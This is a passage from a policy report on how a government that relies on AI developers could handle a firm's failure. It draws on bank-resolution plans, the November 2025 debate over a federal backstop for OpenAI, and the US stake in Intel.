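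Plans for failure are the more important idea for a government that depends on an AI firm, because they let it punish the firm without losing the service. When American regulators close a bank, usually on a Friday, they often reopen it on Monday under another owner or their own management. Shareholders may lose everything, but depositors barely notice. A regulator who can do this has much less to fear from revoking a licence.

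An AI version would let someone else keep a model running after its developer had failed or lost the right to sell it. This looks technically easier than it was with banks, because a model is a set of files that a cloud company can run for its existing users. Anthropic told the California court that it can't reach copies of Claude once the military has installed them. A contract could have a cloud provider hold the model's weights for this purpose. But the copy would quickly become outdated as rivals released better models and attackers found new ways around its safeguards, and the new operator would lack the people who knew how to fix it. The plan would give an agency perhaps a year to switch to another model, which is about the longest estimate anyone gave for replacing Claude.

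The Swiss authorities had a plan for Credit Suisse's failure and chose not to use it, which is a warning about relying on such plans. But a bank's failure can spread to other banks in ways that an AI developer's failure probably wouldn't spread to its competitors. Depositors who see one bank fail may withdraw their money from others. If OpenAI closed, its customers would go to Anthropic and Google, and the main danger would be that those firms ran short of computing power.

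### Whether Washington would rescue an AI firm

The question of a government rescue for OpenAI came up publicly in November 2025. The company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips over eight years, many times its revenue. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that it hoped for financing from banks and private equity, and perhaps for government support. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper because taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI couldn't. Within hours she wrote that the company wasn't seeking one and that the word had confused her point.

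David Sacks, the White House adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, the others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that made bad decisions. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he saw as a separate matter. OpenAI had also asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres.

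Sacks's argument fits this report's formula, since a government with five interchangeable suppliers can let one fail. It works when a single firm fails for reasons of its own. It works less well if investors lose faith in the whole industry, the situation Brown and Dinç describe, because the government would then face several failing developers along with the cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders they owe money to. Later that November, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Critics took this as an argument for a rescue, though he may only have been defending the investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has since pressed the White House and OpenAI about the possibility of a bailout.

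The US government has shown it will put money into a technology company it considers strategic. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Intel was much harder to replace than an AI developer because no other American company could make the most advanced chips.

Guaranteeing an AI developer's debt would make the government depend on the firm in a new way. A safety rule that delayed a model would already deprive the government of a tool it uses as a customer. If it were also a guarantor, it could lose money, because a developer that can't release its next model may not be able to repay its lenders. The 2008 rescues suggest that a government has the most influence while a firm needs its help. Paulson could set terms for nine banks in an afternoon because they needed the American market and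 the crisis had made them need it more. A government that wanted safety conditions in return for a guarantee would have to write them in before it signed.
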